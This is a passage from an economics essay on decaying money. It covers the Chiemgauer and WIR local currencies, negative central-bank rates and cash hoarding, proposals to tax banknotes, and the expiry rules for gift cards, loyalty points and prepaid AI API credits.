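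The ratio of three is probably about right, but it doesn't measure the effect of decay. The figure for the euro or the D-Mark includes money that people keep in current accounts for emergencies, whereas hardly anyone keeps emergency savings in Chiemgauer. Many shoppers never hold Chiemgauer at all, because the scheme's card debits euros from their bank account a few days after they pay, and the Chiemgauer first appear in the shop's account. The shopper's idle money therefore lowers the euro's measured velocity. As in the comparison between the dollar and American scrip, the national figure also leaves out payments between firms, which the Chiemgauer's turnover includes.

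A fairer test compares local currencies with one another. Godschalk found few to compare:

| Currency | Holding charge | Velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Bethel money, Bielefeld | None | About 14 |
| Chiemgauer, 2009 | 8% a year | 10.6 |
| Langenegger Talente, Austria, 2009 | None | 4 |

Neither the fastest nor the slowest of the three currencies has a holding charge. Bethel money, the fastest, has circulated since 1908 in a large church-run care institution, whose staff and residents can spend it close to where they live and work. That alone would explain its speed. Godschalk concluded that the data weren't yet enough to judge the effect of decay, and three currencies could hardly have settled the question. The Chiemgauer's figure is also partly an estimate, because the issuer could measure payments between accounts exactly but had to estimate those in notes from surveys of shops.

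Changes in the rate within one currency would be better evidence, because the shops and members stay the same. The Sterntaler, another Bavarian regional currency, cut its charge from 3% to 2% a quarter in 2008, but Godschalk gives no velocity for either period. The Chiemgauer's accounts could also be used to test whether the charge makes firms spend. If it does, their payments should bunch up shortly before the 90 free days run out. Most firms never pay the charge, but that isn't evidence either way, because firms that would have spent their money within a month anyway wouldn't pay it. Gelleri and Stodder instead used statistical models to study how use of the Chiemgauer rises and falls with the wider economy. They found significant local effects, but the currency has always had a holding charge, so its history has no period without one for comparison.

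I would put more weight on who uses these currencies and how they can get out of them. Chiemgauer members change euros in order to spend them at a particular set of shops and can't change them back, so the money gets spent. There is a hint of this in the town of Traunstein. In 2023 a climate programme put 150,000 Chiemgauer into circulation there as rewards, such as 100 for installing solar panels on a balcony, and Gelleri credits it with raising turnover in the town from about 1 million to 1.5 million. That increase came from giving more money to people who had a use for it, not from the holding charge.

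### The WIR without decay

The Swiss WIR, which both supporters and critics of decaying money cite, had a holding charge only on its small stamped notes, according to Godschalk. The usual story is that the WIR dropped its holding charge and then flourished. Godschalk traces this to a 1998 book by Tobias Studer, which suggested that the charge had applied to the whole system until 1948. The WIR did give up its formal commitment to Gesell's doctrine by 1952, as September reports.

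The WIR's growth is hard to reconcile with the view that a local currency must lose value over time. Its turnover reached about 2.5 billion francs a year in the early 1990s and was still 1.6 billion in 2009, roughly 200 times the Chiemgauer's. It reached this size even though it circulated slowly. In the early 2000s its annual turnover was only about twice the credit outstanding, a far lower velocity than any in the table.

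The gap has more to do with the number of members than with how much each one trades. In 2009 the average WIR business had a turnover of about 23,500 WIR francs, or some €15,500, while the Chiemgauer's 400 firms average about €12,500 each. Firms joined the WIR because it lent to them cheaply. The WIR creates its money by making loans, so a builder could borrow WIR francs to pay a plumber without first getting any Swiss francs. By contrast, every Chiemgauer in circulation needs a euro that somebody has already earned.

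The WIR cooperative also did not let members redeem their balances for Swiss francs. Although the balances carried no holding charge, members with more WIR than they could spend sold it to other members at a discount, sometimes through newspaper advertisements. The cooperative banned this trade in 1973.

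## Negative interest rates and the exit into cash

Gesell wanted to charge people for holding banknotes. In the 21st century, central banks instead began charging commercial banks for the reserves they keep at the central bank, but not for notes. An interest rate of −0.5% on reserves is demurrage of 0.5% a year, which a bank can avoid by exchanging its reserves for notes.

Central banks did not apply negative rates to banknotes because they had no practical way to do so. Ilgmann (2011), in *Silvio Gesell*, points out that deducting interest from an account is as easy as adding it, because the account is in somebody's name. A banknote belongs to whoever holds it, and the issuer doesn't know who that is.

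A single bank can get rid of reserves by making a loan or buying a bond, but the payment ends up in another bank's account at the central bank. The banks' total reserves fall only if someone takes out notes or the central bank itself withdraws money. Swiss banks held more reserves in 2019, the fifth year of a 0.75% charge, than in 2018, because the Swiss National Bank (SNB) was creating francs to buy foreign currency.

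### How far rates can fall before hoarding pays

Suppose the charge on an account is r a year, and storing and insuring notes costs a proportion s of their value a year. Moving the notes into a vault and back costs a fixed sum M. An owner who stores an amount x for T years gains

**(r − s)xT − M**

This owner gains from hoarding cash only if the charge r exceeds s + M/(xT), so the central bank can raise the charge to that level without driving the owner into cash. An owner who needs the money for payments will tolerate a higher charge, because notes in a vault can't be used to pay salaries.

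Keeping €10 million in an account at −0.5% costs €50,000 a year. If storing and insuring the same sum in cash costs 0.25%, or €25,000 a year, and moving it to and from storage costs €20,000 in total (both figures are invented), the owner loses €7,500 by switching to cash for six months. The owner gains €5,000 by switching for one year and €30,000 for two. The break-even point is just under ten months, so the decision depends on how long the owner expects the negative rate to last.

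Storage space for cash costs very little. In €500 notes, €10 million is 20,000 notes, or a tight stack of about 26 litres. The price-comparison site moneyland.ch (2015) found that small safe-deposit boxes at Swiss banks cost between 6 and 35 francs a litre per year, so the rent would be under 1,000 francs a year. Insurance, guards and counting cost far more.

In 2015, a Swiss pension fund manager estimated that his fund would save at least 25,000 francs a year on every 10 million it moved into an insured vault. If his bank was passing on the full 0.75% charge, the fund was paying 75,000 francs on that sum, so he put the cost of the vault at no more than 50,000, or 0.5%. At that cost, the €10 million account in the example would only break even. He couldn't test his estimate because the bank refused the withdrawal. According to Mises Wire's *Swiss Bank Refuses Request for Cash Withdrawal!*,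 a second-hand account from an outlet hostile to central banks, the bank replied that "no solution corresponding to your expectations could be found".

### Five central banks below zero

Sweden's central bank cut its deposit rate to −0.25% in 2009, during the financial crisis, but banks kept very little money on deposit at that rate. Longer periods of negative rates came later. The table gives the rate that mattered most for banks' reserves in each case.

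| Central bank | Below zero | Lowest rate | First reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | July 2012 to September 2022, with a break in 2014 | −0.75% | February 2015 |
| Euro area | June 2014 to July 2022 | −0.50% | September 2019 |
| Switzerland | January 2015 to September 2022 | −0.75% | January 2015 |
| Sweden | February 2015 to January 2020 | −0.50% | February 2016 |
| Japan | February 2016 to March 2024 | −0.10% | February 2016 |

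The euro area cut its rate below zero in small steps, starting at −0.10%, according to the Bundesbank's *Monthly Report* (2020). Switzerland announced a rate of −0.25% in December 2014 and lowered it to −0.75% before the charge began five weeks later.

None of the five went below −0.75%, so nobody has found out where a general rush into cash would start.

### Vaults and large notes

The clearest evidence of hoarding comes from Germany. German banks held a record €43.4 billion in notes and coins in December 2019, almost three times as much as in May 2014, the month before the ECB began charging. Some were running out of vault space, according to Bloomberg's *German Banks Are Hoarding So Many Euros They Need More Vaults*. The total peaked at €51.7 billion in June 2022, and Barkow Consulting's *German Banks' Cash Holdings Hit Fresh High, But Might Decline Now* (2022) estimated that this saved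 the banks €258 million a year. That estimate includes the €15 billion or so they already held before the charge began. On the extra €37 billion, they saved about €185 million a year before storage costs.

Banks could have had other reasons for holding more cash, so the end of the charge is a better test of its effect than its beginning. On 21 July 2022 the ECB announced that the rate would return to zero on 27 July. Mai (2022) reports in *The end of negative ECB interest rates* that by the end of that month German banks had reduced their cash by €11 billion, more than twice as much as ever before. Their other reasons for holding cash are unlikely to have changed in those ten days.

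This was a lot of cash for the vaults, but German banks had around €1 trillion on deposit at the Bundesbank by then. Less than 4% of their money had moved into cash, even though the charge had lasted eight years.

Switzerland's charge was higher, but the signs of hoarding there are weaker. The Swiss National Bank's *Annual Report 2019* shows that banks held an average of 6.5 billion francs in notes that year, against 481 billion in accounts at the SNB. The total value of notes in circulation, most of them outside the banks, grew by 7.5% in 2015. Growth then slowed every year, to 1.0% in 2019, although the charge stayed at 0.75%. If people had been gradually learning to hoard, growth should have sped up.

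Anyone hoarding francs would choose the 1,000-franc note, which made up 59% of the value of notes in circulation in 2019, so hoarding would raise the average value per note. That average rose from 166 francs in 2015 to 170 in 2017, then fell to 164 by 2019. There may have been some hoarding in the early years, when the franc was also attracting foreign money as a safe currency, but it did not build up.

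Reports of large institutions moving into cash mostly describe trials and plans. The German reinsurer Munich Re said in 2016 that it had put at least €10 million in cash into storage as a test. *German banks considering hoarding cash to avoid negative interest rates* (Lepecq, 2016) reports that Commerzbank, one of Germany's largest banks, was considering storing notes that summer.

Banks moved more money when the exit was electronic. In June 2025 the SNB cut its main rate to zero, and interest rates in the Swiss money market, where banks lend to one another, fell slightly below zero. Within a week, foreign banks had moved 22 billion francs into their accounts at the SNB, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Sight Deposits Soar After SNB Introduced Zero Rate Regime*. That was more than three times what all Swiss banks kept in notes in 2019, and moving it took no vans or vaults. The banks were probably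 escaping a money-market rate of about −0.04%, roughly a twentieth of the charge in 2019.

### How much of the charge reached customers

Most households had no reason to switch to cash, because their banks never charged them. When the SNB announced the negative rate, its chairman, Thomas Jordan, said it would make "no sense" for banks to pass it on to small savers, as Curtis (2014) reported. Banks mostly agreed, for fear of losing customers. Some banks charged later in the period, but usually only on balances above a threshold.

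Small savers had little to gain from hoarding cash. In 2018 the Bundesbank interviewed a representative sample of 2,000 people and found that they kept an average of €1,364 at home or in a safe-deposit box, plus €107 in their wallets (*German households store large amounts of cash*). A bank that passed on the whole 0.5% would have charged only €6.82 a year on €1,364.

Companies paid negative rates more often than households did. Using confidential data on euro-area banks, Altavilla and colleagues found that financially sound banks passed negative rates on to corporate customers without losing deposits, and did so more as rates fell further. The companies with the most cash at these banks responded by holding less of it and investing more. Gesell wanted a charge on notes to have this effect, though here the charge was on bank deposits.

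People can also avoid a charge on holding money by paying their taxes early. In Wörgl, they did this to get rid of notes that were about to lose 1% of their value. In 2016 the Swiss canton of Zug stopped giving a discount for early tax payments because it didn't want to hold the money.

### Charging only part of the reserves

Banks that couldn't charge their customers had to bear the cost of the negative rate themselves, so central banks reduced it by exempting part of each bank's reserves. They could do this without weakening the policy, because a bank deciding whether to lend another million considers only the rate on that million. As long as the negative rate applies to the last franc or euro of reserves, market interest rates fall by about as much as if it applied to all reserves.

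From the start, the Swiss National Bank exempted part of banks' reserves from its negative rate. The exemption was 20 times the minimum reserves, which are 2.5% of a bank's short-term liabilities. According to the economist Basten, the banking system held about 24 times its minimum reserves at the time, so the negative rate applied to only about a sixth of its reserves. The ECB followed in October 2019 and exempted six times the minimum reserves. Japan used three tiers, with rates of −0.1%, zero and 0.1%.

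In September 2019 the SNB raised the exemption to 25 times the minimum reserves, after the Swiss Bankers Association had complained of "massive structural damage" to the economy, as Swissinfo reported in *SNB bows to pressure from banks for relief from negative rate*. The SNB changed nothing else and nobody seems to have expected the increase, so economists could isolate its effects unusually well. *Tiers of Joy?* (Fuster, Schelling and Towbin, 2021) used confidential balance sheets and individual loan records up to February 2020 to compare Swiss banks whose exemptions rose a lot with those whose exemptions rose little or fell.

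Total exemptions rose by more than 40%, which could save the banks about 875 million francs a year. Banks with larger increases took in more money from other banks and from customers, and charged negative rates on a smaller share of their deposits. They didn't lend more. If a bank's exemption rose by 10% of its total assets, its lending margin rose by less than 0.05 percentage points. The study covers only the first few months, and all three of its authors worked at the SNB.

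The exemption therefore protected banks in the same way that banks protected small savers. In both cases, only those with the most money paid the charge, and the rest had little reason to switch to cash.

### The Swiss cash rule

An exemption reduces the average charge, but a bank above its limit would still save the full 0.75% on each franc it turned into notes. The SNB's rules of December 2014 removed this saving. Its instruction sheet (Swiss National Bank, 2014) defines the exemption as 20 times a bank's minimum reserves, "minus any increase/plus any decrease in the amount of cash held". The SNB measures the change in cash against the same month in a reference year that ended just before the charge began.

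A hypothetical bank has 1,000 million francs at the SNB and an exemption of 800 million. It withdraws 100 million in notes and puts them in its vault.

| Million francs | Before | After, without the cash rule | After, with the cash rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance at the SNB | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |
| Exemption | 800 | 800 | 700 |
| Balance that bears the charge | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Charge per year | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

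Under the rule, the bank pays the same 1.5 million a year as before and also has to store the notes. The SNB doesn't charge the notes directly but instead charges reserves that used to be exempt, so it doesn't need to mark the notes or know where they are. It needs only the cash figures that banks already report for their minimum reserves. Fuster and colleagues call this part of the formula a disincentive for banks to move into cash, and the Bank of Japan adopted a similar deduction for banks whose cash rose sharply.

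The rule worked only while a bank had an exemption to lose. The SNB guaranteed every bank an exemption of at least 10 million francs, so the bank in the example could escape the charge on further withdrawals once it had taken out 790 million, a very large amount of cash for a bank of its size. A larger gap was that the rule applied only to domestic banks. Foreign banks, insurers and other SNB account holders had fixed exemptions that didn't depend on their cash.

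The rule also did not cover cash that customers withdrew. If the pension fund had withdrawn its 10 million francs, its bank would have obtained the notes from the SNB for it. The bank's own cash would have stayed the same, its balance at the SNB would have fallen by 10 million, and it would have saved 75,000 francs a year in charges. If it was passing the whole charge on, it would have lost the same amount in income from the fund. So the bank had no clear financial reason to refuse, and may have done so more because of logistics or because it did not want to start a trend.

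*How to Prevent Cash Hoarding when Interest Rates are Strongly Negative*, by the economist Dirk Niepelt, discusses a suggestion by Fabio Canetg on swissinfo.ch that banks could apply the same rule to depositors, so that a customer who withdrew cash would lose part of an exemption. This would be harder to run because the SNB can see how much cash a bank holds, but a bank sees only what a customer withdraws and cannot tell whether the customer hoarded the cash or spent it, for example on a used car. Niepelt's *Limits on Cash Withdrawals?* quotes a report in which an SNB spokesman said the SNB also has the legal power to regulate how, where and when notes are drawn. That power is blunter, and such rules would bind those who draw notes from the SNB itself, mainly banks and cash-handling firms.

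When the SNB raised the exemption in 2019, it began subtracting all of a bank's cash, not just the increase, so each extra note had the same effect as before. The current formula, in the SNB's *SNB adjusts remuneration of sight deposits* (2026), has no cash deduction. The main rate is zero, and balances above the threshold earn 0.25 percentage points less. In 2025 that charge applied to only 15 billion francs, or 3% of the money at the SNB, according to Bloomberg's *SNB Negative Rate Applies to Just 3% of Cash Parked by Banks* (2025). At 0.25%, holding notes would save a bank little or nothing after storage costs, so the SNB presumably has no need to discourage it.

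### Proposals to charge the notes themselves

The Swiss rule discourages banks from switching to cash at moderately negative rates, but some economists wanted much lower rates. Ilgmann reports that an internal US Federal Reserve study put the ideal interest rate at −5% in 2009. At that rate, someone holding €10 million in notes would avoid a charge of €500,000 a year, and almost anyone would find it worthwhile to pay for a vault.

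Marvin Goodfriend, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, proposed a "carry tax" on cash in 2000. Each note would have a magnetic strip recording when it last left a bank, and the bank would deduct the tax when the note was deposited. At 4% a year, someone depositing a €100 note that had been out for 18 months would receive €94. Tax would also build up on notes kept in a safe. But whoever deposited a note would pay the tax for all its earlier holders too, much as the Chiemgauer's charge falls on whoever has the note on renewal day, so shops would want to read the strip before accepting a note.

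Willem Buiter and Nikolaos Panigirtzoglou, who in 2003 called their plan "Gesell's solution", wanted notes to bear interest, which could be negative. They saw that holders would come forward to collect positive interest but not to pay negative interest, so the issuer would have to mark the notes on which the holder had paid and penalise anyone caught with an unmarked one. In 2009 Gregory Mankiw of Harvard described a cheaper method, which he credited to a student. The central bank would announce that in a year's time it would draw a digit from 0 to 9, and every note whose serial number ended in that digit would stop being money. Holding notes would then cost 10% a year on average, with no need for stamps or strips.

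Ruchir Agarwal and Miles Kimball, in work for the International Monetary Fund from 2015, would leave the notes as they are and change what a bank gets for them. The central bank would set an exchange rate between notes and deposits. If the interest rate on deposits were −4%, the rate would begin at one to one and fall by 4% over the year:

1. In January a saver withdraws €100,000 and receives notes with a face value of €100,000.
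2. In December the saver pays them back in and the account rises by €96,000.
3. A neighbour who left €100,000 in the bank also has €96,000.

The hoarder has gained nothing and has had to pay for storage. Someone who withdrew €96 in December would get €100 in notes, so people who use cash for shopping would lose only the value the notes lost between withdrawal and spending. When interest rates rose again, the central bank could move notes back towards par. Kenyan shopkeepers similarly marked down Sarafu by charging more in it than in shillings, but the central bank would publish its markdown in advance.

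Kenneth Rogoff, a Harvard economist, argued in *The Curse of Cash* (2016) for withdrawing large notes over many years and keeping only small ones, which would also make tax evasion and crime harder. This would make hoarding more expensive but would not tax it. €10 million takes up about 850 litres in €10 notes, compared with 26 in €500 notes, and the largest safes that moneyland.ch found at Swiss banks held more than 20,000 litres. The extra cost would come mainly from counting and moving the notes. That cost might lower the floor on interest rates by a fraction of a percentage point, but it would hardly stop a hoarder at −5%. A complete ban on cash would, and Thiele (2015), then on the board of the Bundesbank, set out the argument that abolishing cash would give monetary policy more room.

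### Objections, and why nobody has tried it

Poorer and older people use cash most, so they would pay more of a tax on notes than others would. Rogoff proposes keeping small notes and giving everyone a free basic account. That would protect people who shop with cash, but it would do less for people who save in notes because they don't trust banks, or who live where the payment network often fails.

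Under Agarwal and Kimball's plan, a shop might need two prices for everything, one in notes and one in deposits. They expect shops to ignore a small gap, as many already do with card fees. That is believable after a year at −4%, but after three years notes would be worth 11.5% less than deposits, and few shops could afford to treat them as equal. Rents, wages and debts would have to be fixed in deposits, and laws that oblige creditors to accept notes at face value would have to change.

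Even if notes cost as much to hold as deposits, savers can still buy gold or foreign money, which are among the substitutes Keynes listed. These are riskier because their prices move, and a saver who buys dollars to avoid losing 4% can easily lose 10% when the exchange rate changes. The SNB brought in negative rates to make the franc less attractive, so it wanted savers to sell francs for euros rather than put them in a safe.

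The political objection is the hardest to answer. To many people, a €100 note that the state deliberately makes worth €96 looks like confiscation. Supporters reply that 4% inflation takes just as much from the holder, and that people have put up with it for most of the past century. The arithmetic is right, but people see the two losses differently, because inflation doesn't change the number on the note and nobody announces in advance how much value cash will lose over the year.

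Central banks have not adopted any of these plans, and since 2022 they have had less need to. In September 2026 the SNB kept its rate at zero, the lowest in the world, while the ECB and the Federal Reserve were raising theirs, according to Bloomberg's *SNB Eases Threat of Franc Intervention as Rate Held at Zero*. In 2019, when rates were negative in both the euro area and Switzerland, euro-area central banks stopped issuing the €500 note, citing its use by criminals, while the SNB issued a new version of its 1,000-franc note that March. Existing €500 notes remain valid.

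## Gift cards, loyalty points and other credit that expires

Central banks struggled to charge people for holding banknotes because nobody records who holds which note. But a shop that sells gift cards records each balance under the card's number, so it can set the balance to zero on a date it announced in advance.

When a shop sells a $50 gift card, it receives $50 in cash and owes the holder $50 of goods until the card is used or expires. Without an expiry date, that debt could last for decades. The date also brings customers in sooner, and many spend more than the card holds. The shop usually keeps any balance that is never redeemed, which is called breakage.

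### What unused credit does to the accounts

Some people think accounting rules force companies to set an expiry date. In *Anthropic expires paid credits after a year* (2025), a user called maytc posted a warning that an organisation's prepaid credits with the AI company Anthropic were about to lapse. Another user blamed accounting: "If the credits last indefinitely, any unused credits cannot be counted as revenue."

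A company doesn't always need an expiry date to record unused credit as revenue. Under the American and international revenue rules in force since 2018 (ASC 606 and IFRS 15), a company that can estimate from experience how much credit customers will never use records that amount as revenue gradually, as they use the rest. A company that can't make the estimate has to wait until further use becomes very unlikely, so an expiry date helps it. The commenter's example fits this second case, because his employer had given a single customer hundreds of thousands of dollars in credits that never expired, and one customer is a poor basis for an estimate.

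Suppose a shop sells $100,000 of gift cards and expects customers never to use 10% of the total.

| | Customers spend | Breakage recorded | Total revenue | Still owed on the books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On sale | $0 | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Year 1 | $54,000 | $6,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Year 2 | $36,000 | $4,000 | $40,000 | $0 |

In the first year customers spend 60% of the $90,000 the shop expects them to use, so it records 60% of the expected breakage. By the end of the second year the shop has removed the debt from its books, although customers still hold $10,000 of cards. If the cards never expire and people bring them in later, the shop has to honour them and its estimate was wrong. In some American states, unused balances eventually go to the state as unclaimed property, and the issuer can't count that money as revenue.

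Unspent credit can build up when it has no deadline, as it has at Starbucks, whose stored-value cards don't expire, though its loyalty points can. According to *Deferred Revenue*, a note to its accounts, the company owed customers $1,567.5 million on cards and points at the start of its 2024 financial year. Customers added $15,807.1 million during the year, and Starbucks recorded $15,665.1 million as revenue from redemptions and breakage together. After a currency adjustment of $9.2 million, it owed $1,718.7 million, an increase of almost 10%. A year later it owed $1,751.7 million.

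Starbucks's breakage, the card balances it expects customers never to spend, has recently been around $200 million a year. That is little more than 1% of what customers load each year, but about an eighth of the total balance they hold on average. Holders of Wörgl's stamped notes paid a similar rate, 12% a year, but all of them paid it, whereas Starbucks's breakage falls entirely on people who lose or forget their cards.

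Starbucks also gains from balances that customers do intend to spend, because it pays no interest on them. At an illustrative 4% interest rate, the average balance of about $1.64 billion would be worth $66 million a year to the company. An issuer with loyal customers therefore has a reason to let them hold credit. Still, people who load $25 for a few weeks of coffee don't need a deadline to spend it. Customers turned the balance over about 9.5 times in 2024, close to the Chiemgauer's 10.6, without any charge for holding it.

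### Three kinds of card in France

Comparing issuers can't isolate the effect of a deadline, because their customers and shops differ too. Boehm, Fize and Jaravel (2025) avoided this problem with a randomised experiment in *Five Facts about MPCs*. The MPC, or marginal propensity to consume, is the share of extra money that a household spends.

In late April 2022 they posted debit cards loaded with €300 to 915 customers of a French banking group, timed to arrive at the start of May. The customers could use it wherever shops accepted MasterCard, but they couldn't withdraw cash or transfer the money to another account. Chance decided which of three cards each person received:

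- The first had no real deadline. After five months, the bank paid anything left into the customer's ordinary account.
- The second expired after three weeks, and the customer lost whatever remained.
- The third lost about 10% a week. The bank deducted €30 if the balance was above €200, €20 if it was between €100 and €200, and €10 if it was lower.

The researchers used the bank's records to count each household's total card spending and cash withdrawals, not only what it spent with the new card. They compared these totals with those of more than 80,000 households that had received nothing.

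| Card | People | Left on an unused card after three weeks | Extra spending after four weeks | Share of the €300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 379 | €300 | €70 | 23% |
| Expires after three weeks | 268 | €0 | €183 | 61% |
| Loses about 10% a week | 268 | €210 | €106 | 35% |

Across the three groups, people had spent 84% of the money on the cards within two months, but their total spending rose by much less. Many bought their groceries with the new card and left their salary in the bank. In effect, ordinary shopping let them move the €300 from a restricted card to an unrestricted account, at no cost and without breaking any rule.

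The effect of the deadline is surprising. The average household spent about €418 a week, so it could have used up the €300 in three weeks without buying anything extra. Boehm and colleagues conclude that people don't treat all their money as interchangeable, and suggest that a deadline draws attention to the card. Many people with a deadline or a weekly charge still paid for things with their usual card while money remained on the new one. Half of the participants also received a letter urging them to spend the money soon, on French products and on things they would not otherwise have bought, but their spending did not differ significantly from that of the other half.

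The evidence is weaker on whether expiry works better than decay. Only the gap between the expiring card (61%) and the card without a deadline (23%) is statistically significant, and it is no longer significant after two or three months. The result for the card with a weekly charge is not significantly different from either of the others. The evidence on timing is clearer. People whose cards lost value each week spent about €130 extra in the first week, most of it presumably to beat the first deduction, and nothing extra after that. People with the expiring card spread their extra spending over all three weeks.

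Durable goods such as furniture and electronics made up half of the extra spending in the group with the weekly charge, but only a fifth in the group with the expiring card, which spent more than half of its extra money on services. Durable goods keep some of their value, unlike services such as haircuts, so the weekly charge may have led people to buy them as a substitute store of value. But each group had only 268 people, so a few large purchases could account for the difference.

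Some people given the expiring card never used it and lost the full €300. Extra spending averaged 61% of the transfer across the whole group, but 70% among those who used the card at all. If people who never used the card spent nothing extra, about one in eight people in the group never used it, despite two letters, a message from their bank adviser and a balance they could check on their phones.

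These households had received a gift and had other money to live on. The bank group left out customers it considered financially fragile. Boehm and colleagues say the experiment wasn't meant to show how people would react to a charge on their main account.

### Longer deadlines and lower use

Suzanne Shu and Ayelet Gneezy found in *Procrastination of Enjoyable Experiences* (2010) that people were less likely to use a voucher when they had longer to do so. They gave people vouchers for a treat at a pastry shop, valid for either three weeks or two months. About 68% of the two-month group expected to use theirs, compared with 50% of the three-week group. Only 6% of the two-month group did, compared with 31% of the three-week group.

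The test was small, but the wide gap suggests that a generous deadline can raise an issuer's breakage. People assume they will have more time later and keep putting off the visit. Breakage also depends heavily on the credit itself. A three-week deadline left more than two thirds of the pastry vouchers unused but only about one in eight of the French cards, which were worth far more and worked in almost any shop.

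Air Miles, a Canadian loyalty scheme, tried a deadline on a much larger scale. It announced in 2011 that points would expire five years after members earned them, so the first would lapse at the end of 2016. As that date approached, members hurried to redeem their points and complained that they couldn't get through by phone or find rewards worth having. The company dropped the rule on 1 December 2016. Its American owner, Alliance Data, cut its estimate of the share of points that members would never use from 26% to 20%, and that change alone reduced its revenue by about $240 million. Because members were also angry, the rush isn't a clean measure of what a deadline does. But it shows a weakness of giving many people the same deadline, since the issuer has to meet several years of claims in a few weeks.

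Many airlines let miles expire only when an account has been inactive for a set period, often between 18 months and three years. Unlike a fixed life for each month's miles, this rule doesn't limit how large a balance can grow. If any activity resets the period for the whole balance, a member can keep a million miles from expiring by earning a few dozen more every year.

### Selling credit before it lapses

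People can sell unwanted gift cards to websites such as CardCash, which buy them below face value and resell them at a smaller discount. Sellers commonly lose 10% to 30% of the face value, and they lose least on cards for big chains that nearly everyone uses. Someone who would otherwise let a $100 card expire gains from any price above zero, so a short deadline makes people willing to accept bigger discounts.

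When someone resells a $100 gift card for $90, the issuer still owes the same goods, only to a different person. But it is less likely to gain from breakage, the balance that customers never spend, because someone who has just paid $90 for a card will probably use it. This gives issuers a reason to dislike resale even when no fraud is involved.

Airlines usually forbid members to sell their miles, but brokers get around this rule without transferring any miles. The member uses miles to book a flight in the name of the broker's customer, and the broker pays the member. The airline sees only a member booking a ticket for someone else, which it allows. If it discovers the payment, it can cancel the ticket and close the member's account.

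Holders can turn credit they can't sell into cash by buying goods with it and reselling them. For example, someone can use a gift card to buy a phone and sell it unopened, losing perhaps a tenth of its price. The loss depends on what the shop stocks. It is small at an electronics chain and very large at a café, where the food has little resale value.

### What the law allows

Gift cards get more legal protection than most prepaid credit, partly because the recipient usually didn't choose the terms. The issuer has the buyer's money whether or not the card is used, and few people would go to court over $20. A short expiry date lets the issuer profit when customers forget to use their cards.

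In the United States, the CARD Act of 2009 requires the money on a gift card to last at least five years from the date of issue or the last time someone added money. It also restricts dormancy fees, which issuers charge on unused cards. Issuers may charge these fees only after a year without activity, at most once a month, and only if they disclosed them. Under these rules, a $50 card with a $3 monthly fee from the thirteenth month would be empty after 29 months, well before the five years are up. Dormancy fees are a form of demurrage, but they are flat, so $2.50 a month takes 10% of a $25 card and only 1% of a $250 card. The Act doesn't apply to loyalty points or promotional cards.

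In Australia, gift cards sold since November 2019 must last at least three years, and issuers may not charge most fees after the sale. Ontario has a stricter rule for loyalty points, which may not expire because of age alone. The province passed that law in December 2016, days after Air Miles dropped its expiry deadline.

Shu and Gneezy's result raises a doubt about long minimum expiry periods, since people with more time may be less likely to use their credit. But their experiment compared three weeks with two months, not one year with five. A longer period also protects people who find an old card that would have expired under a short deadline.

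Japan's Payment Services Act gives issuers of prepaid credit a reason to make it expire within six months. An issuer whose customers hold more than 10 million yen in credit has to set aside security for at least half of it, so that customers can get some of their money back if the issuer fails. The Act exempts credit that expires within six months of purchase.

### Prepaid credit for AI models

Developers connect their software, including AI agents, to a company's models through an API, a programming interface that charges for each request. Most pay in advance. OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* and Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?* give the terms for these prepaid credits. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* covers the credits that subscribers buy to keep working after they reach their plan's limits.

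| Credit | Expires | Refunds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | After one year, or 180 days if bought in Japan after 13 November 2026 | Only in exceptions such as billing errors, service failures or where the law requires it |
| Anthropic API | After one year | None |
| Anthropic, for subscribers | After 12 months if bought from 7 December 2026; earlier purchases don't expire | Only in exceptions such as fraud, some account changes or where the law requires it |

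OpenAI doesn't say why its credits expire sooner in Japan, but it probably chose 180 days to stay within the exemption from the Payment Services Act. Users in maytc's discussion raised the American five-year rule, but it probably doesn't cover these credits, because the CARD Act excludes reloadable credit that the seller doesn't market as a gift card and covers only products meant mainly for personal or household use.

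Some AI credit lasts only a month. According to The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use*, Anthropic planned to start giving subscribers a separate allowance for automated use on 15 June 2026. It would be worth $20 to $200 a month, depending on the plan. Any unused allowance would lapse at the end of each billing cycle, so a subscriber could not accumulate more than one month's worth.

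OpenAI also combines expiry with a balance cap. The cap rises with the account's "trust tier", which the company sets from the customer's record of usage and payment. India's central bank instead raises its limit for prepaid wallets when customers prove who they are.

Neither limit is much of a burden for a customer who buys small amounts often. OpenAI sells credit from $5 upwards and turns on automatic purchases by default. A customer who tops up to $20 whenever the balance falls below $5 never has more than $20 at risk. But if a customer stops using the service and expiring credit takes the balance below the threshold, the system presumably buys more, which can also expire a year later.

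The heaviest losses fall on people who buy a lot of credit and use it slowly. *$1,060 in Prepaid API Credits Expired Without a Single Notification*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, is one customer's complaint about such a loss. In another thread, *Expired Credits Are Unacceptable and Bad Customer Policy*, a customer who says they lost more than $1,000 posted a reply from OpenAI's support team. The team confirmed that OpenAI did not send notifications before credits expired and would not restore them. These unverified accounts from angry customers don't show how common such losses are, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes its breakage. Anthropic did warn maytc before the credits expired, and says it will email subscribers before their credits expire.

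OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to sell unused credit. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026) ban selling, transferring, giving away or trading credit, and the company may cancel the credit or close the account of anyone who tries. Anthropic's *Supplemental Credit Terms* (2024) restrict credit to the account that holds it, and customers who close their accounts lose any remaining credit.

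But customers can sell what their credit buys without transferring the credit itself. An account owner can submit other people's requests, pay for them with credit and charge those people directly, much as an airline member can book a flight for a stranger with points. At least one anonymous site appears to offer this. *How billing works* advertises access to Anthropic's models at about 30% below the official price, with credits that never expire. It also offers $500 worth of usage for $45, which contradicts the 30% discount. The page gives no source for the access, which could come from resold credit or misused subscriptions, or the offer could be a fraud.

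If a customer has $1,000 of credit that lapses next week, a sale of this kind would benefit both sides at any price between zero and the official one. The main obstacle is the risk of losing the account, which matters least to a customer who was about to stop using it.

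## Gold sinks, wealth caps and trade limits in online games

OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to sell unused credit. Online game companies have forbidden players to sell gold for far longer, but they face an organised trade. People known as gold farmers collect gold inside a game, often with bots (programs that play automatically), and sell it for real money on websites. Buyers avoid the hours it would take to earn the gold themselves.

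### Where gold comes from and where it goes

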